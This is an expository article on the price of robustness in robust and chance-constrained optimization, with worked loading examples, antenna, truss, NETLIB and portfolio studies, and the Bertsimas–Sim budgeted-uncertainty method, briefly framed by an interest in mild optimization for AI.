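# The measured price of robustness in robust and chance-constrained optimization

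## What a price of robustness is and how it is measured

Robust optimization is the branch of operations research, the mathematics of planning, that deals with uncertain data. An ordinary optimization model treats its data as exact. A power company's model uses one figure for tomorrow's demand, a haulier's model uses one figure for the weight of each parcel, and the computer finds the best plan for those figures. If the figures turn out slightly wrong, the plan may fail outright, because the best plan tends to use up all the slack. Robust optimization seeks a plan that works across a range of data. Chance-constrained optimization, which is closely related, seeks a plan that works with at least a stated probability, such as 99%. Either way, the planner gives up some of the performance that the unprotected plan has on paper. Operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness and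 usually state it as a percentage of the best value available without protection.

People concerned with AI safety want such figures because mild optimization, which some of them propose, might reduce performance too much. Mild optimization means any method that deliberately stops an AI system short of the highest score it could find. Engineers and planners have accepted a similar-looking loss of performance for decades, and they have often measured it.

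Robust optimization goes back to a 1973 paper by A. L. Soyster on linear programs (problems in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the decisions) whose coefficients could lie anywhere in given sets. According to *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (Goerigk and Schöbel, 2015), it became a field in its own right only in the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and their co-workers gave it a general theory. Their basic idea was to guard against everything that might happen. That suits a bridge or a nuclear power plant, but a railway timetable built this way would need buffers too long to be practical. "The Price of Robustness", by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), named the loss that comes from such protection and offered a way to guard against only a limited number of errors at once. Chance constraints come from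 stochastic optimization, which starts from a probability distribution over the data. That tradition is much older, and Bertsimas (2011) traces it at least to George Dantzig's original paper on the subject.

### The basic definitions

A plan is a list of decisions, for example how much of each item to load. The objective is the number the planner wants to maximize, or minimize if it is a cost. A constraint is a condition the plan must meet, and a plan that meets all its constraints is feasible. The nominal problem is the optimization problem with every uncertain number set to its best estimate, and its solution is the nominal optimum. The uncertainty set contains the data values for which the plan must remain feasible. The robust counterpart is the problem of finding the best plan feasible for every value in that set, where "best" normally means best in the worst case. A chance constraint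 is weaker, since it only has to hold with a stated probability.

In symbols, with x for the plan, a for the data, â for the best estimate of the data, U for the uncertainty set and ε for the permitted probability of failure:

- Objective: f(x, a)
- Constraint: g(x, a) ≤ 0
- Nominal problem: maximize f(x, â) subject to g(x, â) ≤ 0
- Uncertainty set: a ∈ U
- Robust counterpart: maximize the minimum of f(x, a) over a ∈ U, subject to g(x, a) ≤ 0 for every a ∈ U
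- Chance constraint: P(g(x, a) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Three shapes of uncertainty set are common. A box gives each uncertain number its own interval and allows every combination of values, including the one where every number takes its worst value. An ellipsoid is a rounded region around the best estimate that leaves out the box's extreme corners. A budgeted set, which Bertsimas and Sim introduced, keeps the intervals but lets at most a fixed number, Γ, of the coefficients in a constraint take their worst values at once.

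### A loading example

Suppose a vehicle can carry 100 units of weight and there are 200 items to choose from. The best estimate is that each item weighs 1 unit. The items' values run in even steps between 0 and 1, and the loader may take a fraction of an item. The nominal optimum is to take the 100 most valuable items. Their values run from about 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75, so the load is worth 75.

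Suppose every item can weigh up to 10% more than its estimate, and the load must be safe for all such weights. This uncertainty set is a box, and only its worst corner matters, so the robust counterpart is the nominal problem with every weight set to 1.1. Only 100/1.1, or about 90.9, items fit. The k most valuable items are worth k − k²/400 in total, which is 70.2 for 90.9 items. The price of robustness is (75 − 70.2)/75, or 6.3%.

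The vehicle has in effect lost 9% of its capacity, but the load has lost only 6% of its value because the loader drops the least valuable items first. The nine or so items left behind are worth between 0.50 and 0.55 each, while the average item in the original load was worth 0.75. If all the items had been equally valuable, the price of robustness would have been 9.1%, the same as the loss of capacity.

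The price can also be higher than in this example when items cannot be divided. With whole items only, 90 would fit and the price would be 7.0%, but other sets of items can lose far more. If two equally valuable items each weigh exactly half the capacity and either may gain even a little weight, only one can safely be loaded, and half the value is lost. According to Goerigk and Schöbel, a 2013 analysis of such problems put the ratio of protected to nominal value at exactly one half for the least favourable collection of items, when one item at a time may gain anything up to its own weight. Some papers use "price of robustness" for a worst-case bound of this sort, and the loss it implies can be much larger than the loss in any problem a planner really has.

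The price of robustness can be larger than the uncertainty. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and Den Hertog, 2017) describes a case in which protection against 1% of uncertainty is "paid for tenfold" in objective value. It also points out that the robust counterpart may have no solution, in which case the price is undefined.

### Different quantities under one name

Chassein and Goerigk note in *Performance Analysis in Robust Optimization* that authors use the term "price of robustness" in different ways. This matters when comparing figures from different fields, and the loading example shows how much the quantities can differ. The table gives the value of three loads when every item turns out to have the same weight. The hindsight load is the one a loader would choose knowing the weight in advance.

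| Actual weight of each item | Nominal load | Robust load | Hindsight load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 75 | 70.2 | 75 |
| 1.05 | too heavy | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| 1.10 | too heavy | 70.2 | 70.2 |

The simplest measure is the loss in the nominal scenario, which is how much worse the protected plan does if the best estimates turn out to be right. The first row gives this loss as 6.3%. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, measure the price in much this way, as the worsening of the underlying objective relative to a plan that ignores risk. Their example is the delivery of relief supplies after a typhoon in the Philippines, so the loss is a delay. Spreading the trucks over more roads cut the load on the busiest stretch from 31 trucks to 22. Deliveries started more slowly, but both plans had completed about 90% of them after 350 to 400 minutes.

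Another measure compares the protected plan's worst-case value with the nominal optimum. Goerigk and Schöbel give this as the usual definition, expressed as a ratio. In the loading example it also comes to 6.3%, but only because the values of the items are certain. If each item might also lose 10% of its value, the robust load would be the same and its loss in the nominal scenario would still be 6.3%. However, its worst-case value would fall to 63.2, which is 15.7% below the nominal optimum. Most of that gap would come from the drop in item values rather than from the choice of plan.

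*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) shows the same split for a distillation column designed to work in 28 scenarios, which differed in load, feed composition and a thermodynamic property. The operator could adjust the settings once the scenario was known. The paper defines the price of robustness as the loss in the nominal scenario. For the most expensive columns this price was zero, because the protected and unprotected columns both cost 0.902 to run under nominal conditions, in the paper's normalized units. In its worst scenario the protected column cost 0.945 to run, so using that figure instead would give a price of nearly 5%. The zero price covers only running costs, and only for the most expensive columns. The cheapest column that could handle all 28 scenarios cost 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal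 one.

*Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), which concerns local bodies that buy electricity for their residents, reports two figures separately. The first is the adjustment for worst-case market prices that the robust model adds to its objective. The second is the total premium from investing and operating differently, in which lower spending on new capacity partly offsets lost export revenue. The paper uses the term "price of robustness" only for this second figure.

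A planner can also compare the protected plan with the best plan in hindsight. The shortfall is called regret, and it depends on the data. In the table it is 4.8 if the items weigh what they should, 2.3 if they are 5% heavier, and zero if they are 10% heavier. Goerigk and Schöbel cite a 1998 theorem of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski that explains the zero. Under some technical conditions, the robust plan's worst-case value equals the best value attainable in the worst single scenario whenever the uncertainty enters each constraint separately and linearly. The theorem applies to the loading example because it has only one constraint. Even a loader who knew for certain that every item would weigh 1.1 could not beat the robust load, so the worst-case gap of 6.3% comes entirely from how bad the worst case is, not from having to commit before weighing the items.

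All of these figures leave out how much protection the plan provides. A plan with a price of 6% might never fail, or it might fail one time in ten. Chassein and Goerigk take the original sense of the term to be a trade-off between the probability that the plan violates a constraint and the loss in the nominal objective, and they draw it as a curve. In their test problem, a loading problem with uncertain weights and values, the curve was steep near full protection, so accepting a small risk of overload recovered a good deal of value.

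Some methods fix the price of robustness in advance. *A solution robustness approach applied to network optimization problems* (2021) lets the nominal objective worsen by 0%, 1%, 2% or 5%, then looks for the plan that will need the least costly changes later. It counts the cost of those changes separately, and even small allowances reduced that cost significantly. In *Soft robust solutions to possibilistic optimization problems* (2019), the planner also sets a tolerance for extra cost. At a tolerance of zero, the plans were nominal optima with a price of zero, and raising the tolerance made them more robust.

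### Why the realized price can be negative

Goerigk and Schöbel object more fundamentally that the usual ratio counts only the costs of protection. Its benchmark is the nominal plan under nominal conditions, which may never occur if the data are uncertain. Under the conditions that do occur, the nominal plan may be infeasible, and the protected plan may cost less than the nominal plan would have. They add that there is no general rule for a fair evaluation.

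The remaining measure is meant to address this objection. The analyst runs both plans on simulated data, or on real data held back from the planning, and compares their results. But someone must decide what happens when a plan fails. In the loading example, suppose the items weigh 1.1 and the nominal load is 10 units too heavy. If the crew can take off the least valuable items without penalty, they are left with exactly the robust load, worth 70.2, and planning for the worst gains them nothing. If they take items off without regard to value, they keep about 68.2, so the robust load is worth 2 more and its realized price is negative. If the depot turns the whole vehicle away, the nominal load is worth nothing.

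The better load depends heavily on which of these rules applies. Suppose every item weighs 1.1 on heavy days and 1 on all other days. If an overloaded vehicle is turned away, the robust load earns more on average when more than 6.3% of days are heavy, a break-even point equal to the price of robustness. If the crew instead unloads items at random, the robust load earns more only when about 70% of days are heavy.

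Nominal solutions are infeasible often enough to matter. In the test problem of Chassein and Goerigk, the plan based on average weights exceeded the capacity limit in almost half of the simulated cases. This is about what one should expect, since the nominal optimum fills the vehicle to capacity and errors in either direction are equally likely. They assigned an infeasible plan a profit of zero, which is equivalent to turning the vehicle away. Schwientek and colleagues tried adjusting the operating settings of five nominal designs for their distillation column, but between 7 and 15 of the 28 scenarios, depending on the design, still had no feasible setting.

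In *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a negative price of robustness on real weather data. They planned a day's operation of solar panels and a battery for an average household in Kyushu, Japan, using the mean sunshine of March 2022, then tested the plans on the sunshine of March 2023. Where a plan relied on more sun than there was, they scaled down its use of solar power and bought the missing electricity from the grid. After this adjustment, the robust plans cost over 1.1% less than the nominal plan.

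The result shows that the sign can flip, but it is weak evidence about how often it does, because it covers only one month at one place. The robust plans also gave little extra protection. At the worst hour of the day, they overdrew the available solar power by an average of around 40% of expected solar output, compared with 42.3% for the nominal plan. The repair rule is crude too, and a household that could reschedule its battery during the day might well close a gap of 1%.

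When uncertainty affects only the objective, the nominal plan cannot become infeasible, so the case for a negative price is much weaker. Chassein and Goerigk tested this on an assignment problem, which paired each of 20 elements with one of 20 others at the lowest total cost. They drew ten sets of costs at random and ranked each plan's ten results from worst to best. The fully robust plan cost less than the plan based on average costs at the worst result, but more at the other nine.

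## Engineering designs and library linear programs that fail under tiny data errors

A crew can fix an overloaded vehicle by taking a few items off, but some nominal optima fail much more badly, and after data errors that most engineers would ignore. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes such failures in an antenna, a library of linear programs and a load-bearing frame. The price of robustness was over 500% in one version of the antenna and about 0.2% in the frame, so the severity of a failure is a poor predictor of the price of preventing it.

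### An antenna of 40 rings

The antenna consists of 40 concentric rings lying flat. Ring j has a sensitivity pattern D_j(θ), where θ is the angle above the plane, and the pattern of the whole antenna is the weighted sum

D(θ) = x₁D₁(θ) + … + x₄₀D₄₀(θ).

The designer chooses the 40 weights, which set how strongly each ring's output is amplified. At angles between 77° and 90°, nearly straight up, D(θ) must stay between 0.9 and 1. The objective is to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the largest absolute value of D(θ) between 0° and 70°. If the designer checks these conditions only on a finite grid of angles, the problem is a linear program.

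The best weights give a sidelobe level of 0.018, but they are settings of physical devices, and nobody can set them exactly. In 100 trials, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed each weight by its own random error of up to 0.1%. The sidelobe level ranged from 97 to 536, in an antenna whose main beam should have a strength of about 1. With errors of up to 2%, it ranged from 2,469 to 11,552.

The nominal design fails because it relies on enormous positive and negative terms cancelling almost perfectly, to less than 0.02. Nothing in the nominal problem penalizes the large weights that produce these terms. Errors of 0.1% in the weights can change D(θ) by at most 0.1% of the sum of the absolute values of its 40 terms, so a change of about 536 means that this sum is around 536,000 or more in some direction.

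### Interval and ellipsoidal protection

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protected the antenna in two ways, both of which add a buffer to each constraint. Take a constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b in which the best estimate of each coefficient is âⱼ and the true value may differ from it by up to δⱼ either way. Interval protection uses a box as the uncertainty set. The worst value of a coefficient is then âⱼ + δⱼ if xⱼ is positive and âⱼ − δⱼ if xⱼ is negative. Either way the error adds δⱼ|xⱼ|, and the robust constraint is

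Σ âⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

This is still a linear program once an extra variable yⱼ, with −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, replaces each |xⱼ|.

Ellipsoidal protection relies on the fact that independent errors rarely all take their worst values together. Suppose the errors are random and independent, with mean zero and standard deviations σⱼ. The left-hand side then has mean Σ âⱼxⱼ, and because the variances of independent errors add, its standard deviation is √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²). The planner chooses a safety parameter Ω and requires the mean plus Ω standard deviations to stay within the limit:

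Σ âⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b.

If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), and Ω = 5.24 brings it below one in a million.

The same constraint is the exact robust counterpart for an ellipsoid in which each coefficient is âⱼ + Ωσⱼzⱼ, where z can be any vector of length at most 1. The errors then add Ω Σ σⱼxⱼzⱼ, which is largest when z points the same way as the vector with entries σⱼxⱼ. Its largest value is Ω times the length of that vector, which is the square root above. The resulting problem is no longer linear, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that it is a conic quadratic program, a type that computers can solve efficiently.

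The ellipsoidal buffer is usually smaller because, with n similar terms, it grows with the square root of n, while the interval buffer grows with n. In the loading example, suppose each item's weight has an independent random error, uniformly distributed between −10% and +10%. Interval protection still limits the load to 90.9 items, and its price of robustness is 6.3%. Ellipsoidal protection with Ω = 5.24 allows about 97 items at a price of about 2.0%, and still keeps the chance of overloading below one in a million.

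The ellipsoidal method loses its advantage when there are few terms. If the errors are evenly distributed and the terms are of equal size, interval protection needs the smaller buffer for nine terms or fewer. The advantage also depends on the errors being independent. If rain has soaked the whole shipment and every item weighs 1.1, the 97 items weigh about 107 and overload the vehicle. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend the ellipsoidal method only where there are strong reasons to think that the errors are random, with a known distribution in which extreme values are very rare.

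### The price of protecting the antenna

The table gives the sidelobe levels of the three designs. The ranges cover 100 random draws.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed both robust designs for errors of 0.1%, but both also held up in random draws with errors of 2%. The only violation was in the ellipsoidal design, which missed the limits on the main beam by at most 0.009. The robust constraints protect the designs by ruling out huge weights. In the main beam, the interval buffer has to fit inside both edges of a band only 0.1 wide, so at an error of 0.1%, the absolute values of the 40 terms can add up to at most 50.

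The robust sidelobe levels are 3.6 and 6.1 times the nominal one, so the price of robustness is about 260% and 510%. These percentages are a poor measure of what a designer gives up, because nobody could build the nominal antenna accurately enough to achieve its computed sidelobe level. Since the effect of the errors is proportional to their size, even in the best of the 100 draws the nominal weights would have to be accurate to about one part in two million for the nominal design to match the ellipsoidal one. The ratios also compare small numbers. Sensitivity is proportional to the square of D, so the nominal sidelobe level of 0.018 means about 0.03% of the sensitivity at the peak of the main beam, and the lower robust level of 0.065 means about 0.4%. Some engineers would care about that difference, but building the nominal design would not give them the lower level.

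The ratio also changes with the objective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed the same 40-ring antenna to minimize the root-mean-square distance between its pattern and an ideal one. The distance was 0.014 for the nominal design and 0.025, or 1.8 times as much, for a design protected against 2% errors. *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) covers a smaller antenna with ten elements, where the objective is to minimize the largest gap between the actual pattern and a target. Protection against 1% errors raised that gap by 39%, from 0.0589 to 0.0815, though Nemirovski remarks that the nominal figure "exists only in our imagination". A more practical measure for this antenna is the share of energy that goes in the intended direction. The nominal design achieved 85% without errors, but only about 16% on average with errors of 0.1%. The robust design achieved 72% with errors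 of 1%.

### Ninety problems from a public library

The antennas might be unusual cases. To see how common such fragility is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, 2000) examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library of mostly real-world problems used as a standard test for optimization software. They had to guess which coefficients were uncertain. A coefficient such as 1 or 0.5 probably reflects the structure of the problem, while one such as 8.598819 is more likely to be a measurement or a forecast. They therefore treated a coefficient in an inequality as exact if it was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and as uncertain otherwise.

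They treated all coefficients in equality constraints as exact. This probably affects the price of robustness a good deal, since a fixed plan generally cannot satisfy an equation whose coefficients vary, and many of the robust problems might otherwise have had no solution.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski add in *Robust Optimization* (2009) that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in the problem PILOT4.

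PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal and colleagues print constraint 372 in full along with the nominal solution, so readers can check the arithmetic. One term has a coefficient of exactly 1 and contributes +104,958.3. Seven others have uncertain coefficients and together contribute −104,934.9. The remaining terms are zero, so the total is 23.4, exactly the minimum the constraint allows. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all off by 0.1% in the wrong direction, the total falls by 104.9, or about 450% of the required 23.4. (The 2002 article attributes the 450% to errors of 0.01%, which must be a slip.) The constraint also failed in about half of 1,000 random draws with errors of up to 0.1%, and in 18% of the draws the shortfall was more than 150% of the required amount.

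As in the antenna design, the solution fails because large terms cancel and leave a small remainder that has to be right. The 450% violation is also large because it is measured relative to a small right-hand side. The shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of the quantities involved. Whether it would have mattered depends on what the constraint represented and how easily someone could have made up the difference, and a benchmark file doesn't contain that information. The library problems were not being used to make real decisions. Small repairs do not always work, though. MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, warns that the nominal solution sometimes needs complete reshaping before it is feasible for the true data.

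Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report that protecting the plans against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%. This may be because small changes are enough. In constraint 372, for example, raising the large positive term by 0.1% would cover the worst case, as long as the other constraints leave room for it.

Interval and ellipsoidal protection gave similar results on these problems, unlike in the antenna problem. Constraint 372 may also help explain this, because it has only seven uncertain terms that matter and the largest makes up half of their total. For the nominal solution, with errors uniformly distributed within 0.1%, an ellipsoidal buffer with Ω = 5.24 would be about 183, while the interval buffer is 105. Nemirovski's lectures show how to use the intersection of a box and an ellipsoid as the uncertainty set, which keeps the buffer no larger than either shape alone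 would require.

### A replication with larger errors

The 1% figure depends on the assumption that the data are accurate to 0.1%, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did not measure that accuracy. Roos and Den Hertog later repeated the test on NETLIB problems with errors of 1%, treating every coefficient with more than two decimals as uncertain. They found 46 problems in which such errors could make the nominal solution infeasible. Five of these had no robust solution. In the other 41, the price of robustness ranged from 0 to 5.1%, with a median of 0.3%, and it was above 1% in 12 of them. For PILOT4 it was 3.6%.

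These results fit the earlier ones reasonably well. On a selection of problems, Roos and Den Hertog found that the price grew in proportion to the size of the errors. If that holds generally, their highest price at 0.1% errors would be about 0.5%. The case with a tenfold price for protection against 1% errors comes from the 2000 study. The typical price is small in both studies, but about one fragile problem in nine could not be protected against 1% errors at all, and the median price excludes these problems.

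Errors in the right-hand sides, which are often demands or capacities, could lead to a higher price of robustness. Of 61 problems with such errors, again at 1%, five had no robust solution, and the highest price of robustness among the rest was 9.1%.

The last part of the protection often accounts for much of the loss in objective value. Roos and Den Hertog measured the expected total constraint violation under the least favourable distribution of errors. In the problem GREENBEA, full protection sacrificed 5.1% of the objective value, but sacrificing 0.1% was enough to remove over 80% of this violation. GREENBEA also has several nominal optima, and choosing the one least sensitive to errors roughly halved the violation without worsening the objective value.

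### A truss that resists only one load

A truss is a frame of thin bars joined at nodes. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized how to distribute a fixed amount of material among possible bars on a 9-by-9 grid of nodes, with the leftmost nodes attached to a wall. They minimized compliance, a measure of how much the truss gives way under a load. They designed the nominal truss for a single load. A stray load 1% as large could produce a compliance 17 times as high as the main load did.

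The robust design used the same 12 nodes as the nominal truss. Its uncertainty set was the smallest ellipsoid containing the main load and all stray loads on those nodes of up to 10% of the main load's size.

| Design | Compliance under the main load | Worst compliance in the uncertainty set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 1.000 | over 3,360 |
| Robust | 1.002 | 1.003 |

The truss's price of robustness is about 0.2%. This is easier to interpret than the antenna's because an engineer could build the nominal truss, and it would reach the benchmark compliance of 1.000 if only the main load acted on it. The study covers only uncertain loads, not errors in bar thickness or material strength.

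Protecting the truss sacrificed little performance. The nominal design gives no material to bars that resist a sideways push, because they do not help against the main load. Moving a little material to these bars makes the truss stable and hardly weakens the rest. Protecting the antenna sacrificed more, because its sidelobe level of 0.018 depended on huge cancelling weights that no protected design could keep.

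## Partial protection in a knapsack, a portfolio and a planning model

Ellipsoidal protection usually sacrifices less of the objective value than interval protection, but it makes the problem nonlinear, which is a serious drawback when decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to load an item. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim sought a buffer that planners could adjust while keeping the problem linear. Their method protects each constraint against up to Γ errors, a limit called the budget of uncertainty.

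### The budgeted constraint

Take the constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b again, with best estimates âⱼ and largest possible errors δⱼ. If coefficient j takes its worst value, the left-hand side rises by δⱼ|xⱼ|. The most that Γ errors can add is therefore the sum of the Γ largest of these amounts. Bertsimas and Sim call this sum the protection function, β(x, Γ), and the robust constraint is

Σ âⱼxⱼ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b.

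Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal constraint, and Γ = n gives interval protection. Γ need not be a whole number, so at Γ = 33.9, 33 coefficients take their worst values and one more moves nine-tenths of the way to its worst value.

The protection function is awkward to optimize because the plan itself determines which errors are the largest. Bertsimas and Sim get around this by writing β as a small linear program. For a fixed plan, it is the maximum of

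Σ δⱼ|xⱼ|uⱼ subject to Σ uⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ uⱼ ≤ 1,

where uⱼ is the fraction of its largest error that coefficient j takes. This program has a dual, a second linear program that minimizes instead of maximizing and has the same optimal value. The dual is to minimize

Γz + Σ pⱼ subject to z + pⱼ ≥ δⱼ|xⱼ|, z ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0.

Any z and pⱼ that meet these conditions give a total of at least β. The planner can therefore replace β with this total and let the computer choose z and pⱼ together with the plan:

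Σ âⱼxⱼ + Γz + Σ pⱼ ≤ b, z + pⱼ ≥ δⱼyⱼ, −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ.

All of these constraints are linear, so the method also works with standard software for whole-number decisions.

The buffer is Γ times a threshold z, plus the excess for each coefficient whose possible effect is larger than z. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (Shao, 2026) uses this to set prices from fixed menus. Once z is fixed, each product's contribution to the buffer no longer depends on the prices of the others. Only zero and the possible error sizes can be optimal thresholds, so a computer can try them all.

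### How large Γ has to be

More than Γ coefficients may deviate from their nominal values, so Bertsimas and Sim also bound the probability that the constraint is violated. They assume that the errors are independent, symmetrically distributed around zero and never larger than δⱼ. With n uncertain coefficients, the probability of a violation is then at most exp(−Γ²/2n).

They also prove a tighter bound, which is the best possible under these assumptions. In the least favourable case, all the coefficients matter equally and each error is at one extreme or the other with equal probability. The question is then how often n coin tosses give at least Γ more heads than tails. If m is the whole part of (n + Γ)/2, μ is the fractional part, and C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l things from n, the bound is

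B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ [(1 − μ)C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)].

For large n this is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. Keeping the probability of a violation below 1% therefore takes a Γ of about 1 + 2.33√n.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from the exponential bound | Γ from the binomial bound | Binomial Γ as a share of n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
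| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The loading example has 200 items, each of which may weigh up to 10% more or less than estimated. Setting Γ = 33.9 requires a buffer of 3.39 units, which leaves room for about 96.6 items, worth 73.3 in total. The price of robustness is 2.3%, compared with 6.3% for full protection.

Part of this price comes from the bound rather than from the uncertainty. For the same items, the exponential bound would require Γ = 42.9 and raise the price to 2.9%. Even the binomial figure is larger than necessary, because it counts all 200 items, and items left at the depot cannot overload the vehicle. A load of whole items never contains more than 100, so Γ = 24.3 is enough, and the price falls to 1.6%.

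*Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) uses this kind of adjustment, following Poss (2014), to match kidney donors with patients. It picks the smallest Γ that meets the target for the number of pairings in the proposed match. *A Parametrized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) similarly uses j in place of n when bounding the probability that the jth on-time job in a schedule finishes late.

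### A knapsack with 200 items

Bertsimas and Sim first tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which items can only be loaded whole. The problem had 200 items and a capacity of 4,000, and each item's weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%.

| Γ | Bound on the probability of overloading | Value of the load | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 5,592 | 0 |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
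| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 48.1 | 0.04% | 5,481 | 1.98% |
| 70.7 | 0.00004% | 5,432 | 2.86% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The ranges the article gives for the random weights and values would produce a nominal optimum of roughly 8,500, so at least one range is probably a misprint. The percentage losses are still plausible because they are not far from those in the loading example.

The loss rises almost linearly, by about 0.04% of the nominal value for each unit of Γ. The bound on the probability of overloading falls by a growing factor, because Γ is squared in the exponent. Lowering the bound from 4.2% to 0.57% reduces the value by about as much as lowering it from 0.57% to 0.04%.

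The article's Theorem 4 gives the marginal price of protection. If Γ rises slightly in one constraint, the objective changes at the rate

−z\*q\*,

where z\* is the optimal threshold in that constraint and q\* is the constraint's dual value, the gain in the objective from one more unit of b. An extra unit of Γ enlarges the buffer by z\*, and each unit of buffer costs q\*. In the loading example at Γ = 33.9, z\* is 0.1 and q\* is about 0.52, the value of the next item in line. The marginal price is their product, 0.052, or 0.07% of the nominal value. The theorem assumes that the primal and dual solutions are both nondegenerate, a technical condition that identical weights can break, but differentiating the value of the load directly gives the same answer.

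A planner can therefore solve the problem once and see which constraints would worsen the objective substantially if protected further. Where z\* or q\* is zero, a little more protection does not worsen the objective.

### A portfolio of 150 assets

In the second experiment, Bertsimas and Sim divided a sum of money among 150 stocks. Stock 1 had an expected return of 1.150 per unit invested, and its actual return could be about 0.024 higher or lower. Both figures rose with the stock's number, reaching 1.200 and 0.29 for stock 150. Bertsimas and Sim chose portfolios to maximize expected return minus the protection function. They tested each portfolio in 10,000 simulations, in which every stock's return was independently set to the top or bottom of its range.

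| Γ | Expected return | Lowest simulated return | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.911 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 1.178 | 1.108 | 0.019 |
| 20 to 40 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 0.013 |
| 45 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 0.024 |

With no protection, all the money goes into stock 150. As Γ rises, the portfolio spreads out until, at about Γ = 17, each stock's share is inversely proportional to its possible error. An error in any one stock's return can then lower the portfolio's return by the same amount, about 0.001. The portfolio stays the same up to about Γ = 40, but the return it guarantees against Γ bad outcomes falls by 0.001 per unit of Γ. Stock 1 alone can never return less than 1.127. Once the diversified portfolio's guaranteed return drops below that figure, the optimal portfolio switches entirely to stock 1.

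The jump is a poor trade if the stocks are independent. The expected return falls from 1.168 to 1.150 and the standard deviation nearly doubles, while the lowest of 10,000 simulated returns improves by only 0.002. Full protection is the right choice only for an investor who thinks more than 40 stocks could plausibly hit their lowest returns together.

The price also depends on what it is a percentage of. The fall in expected return from 1.200 to 1.168 is 2.7% of the final sum but 16% of the profit.

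### PILOT4 with 2% errors

In the third experiment, on the planning model PILOT4 from the NETLIB library, partial protection was only slightly better for the objective than full protection. Bertsimas and Sim let the suspiciously precise coefficients in the model's inequalities vary by up to 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%, which is consistent with the 3.6% that Roos and Den Hertog later found for errors of 1%.

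| Bound on the probability of violation | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.68% |
| 16% | 6.51% |
| 2.3% | 6.90% |
| 0.14% | 7.05% |
| 0 (full protection) | 7.11% |

Even a 50% bound on the probability of constraint violation, which is hardly any protection, incurs more than half of the full price of robustness. By the normal approximation, this bound corresponds to Γ = 1, which protects each constraint against a single error.

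Bertsimas and Sim attribute the difference between PILOT4 and the knapsack to the number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. In PILOT4, no constraint has more than 29, and 21 of the 93 affected constraints have only one, so Γ = 1 protects them fully. With 29 coefficients, a 1% bound on the probability of violation requires Γ of about 13.5, or nearly half of them. The uncertain terms also differ in size, as in constraint 372, so the largest 13 or 14 may account for almost all of the worst case.

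The knapsack, by contrast, has many errors of similar size, which largely cancel. Bertsimas and Sim compare the two problems at a violation probability of 0.01%, where the loss is about 2% in the knapsack and 7% in PILOT4. Part of that gap arises because full protection also causes a larger loss in PILOT4. Relative to full protection, the budgeted method reduces the loss by about 60% in the knapsack and by less than 1% in PILOT4.

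These bounds also apply to each constraint separately. If each of PILOT4's 93 uncertain constraints has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 93%. A planner who wants a 99% chance that the whole plan holds therefore needs a larger Γ in each constraint.

### Errors with a shared cause

Like the ellipsoidal guarantee, the violation bounds rely on the errors being independent. Suppose the loader takes 96.6 items, as the 1% bound allows. If the errors are independent, the vehicle is overloaded about 0.03% of the time even in the least favourable case, where every item is either 10% too heavy or 10% too light. But if a faulty scale has distorted all the estimates by the same percentage, the vehicle is overloaded whenever the items weigh over 3.5% more than estimated. That happens 32% of the time if the shared error is equally likely to be anywhere between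 −10% and +10%, and half the time if it is always at one extreme or the other.

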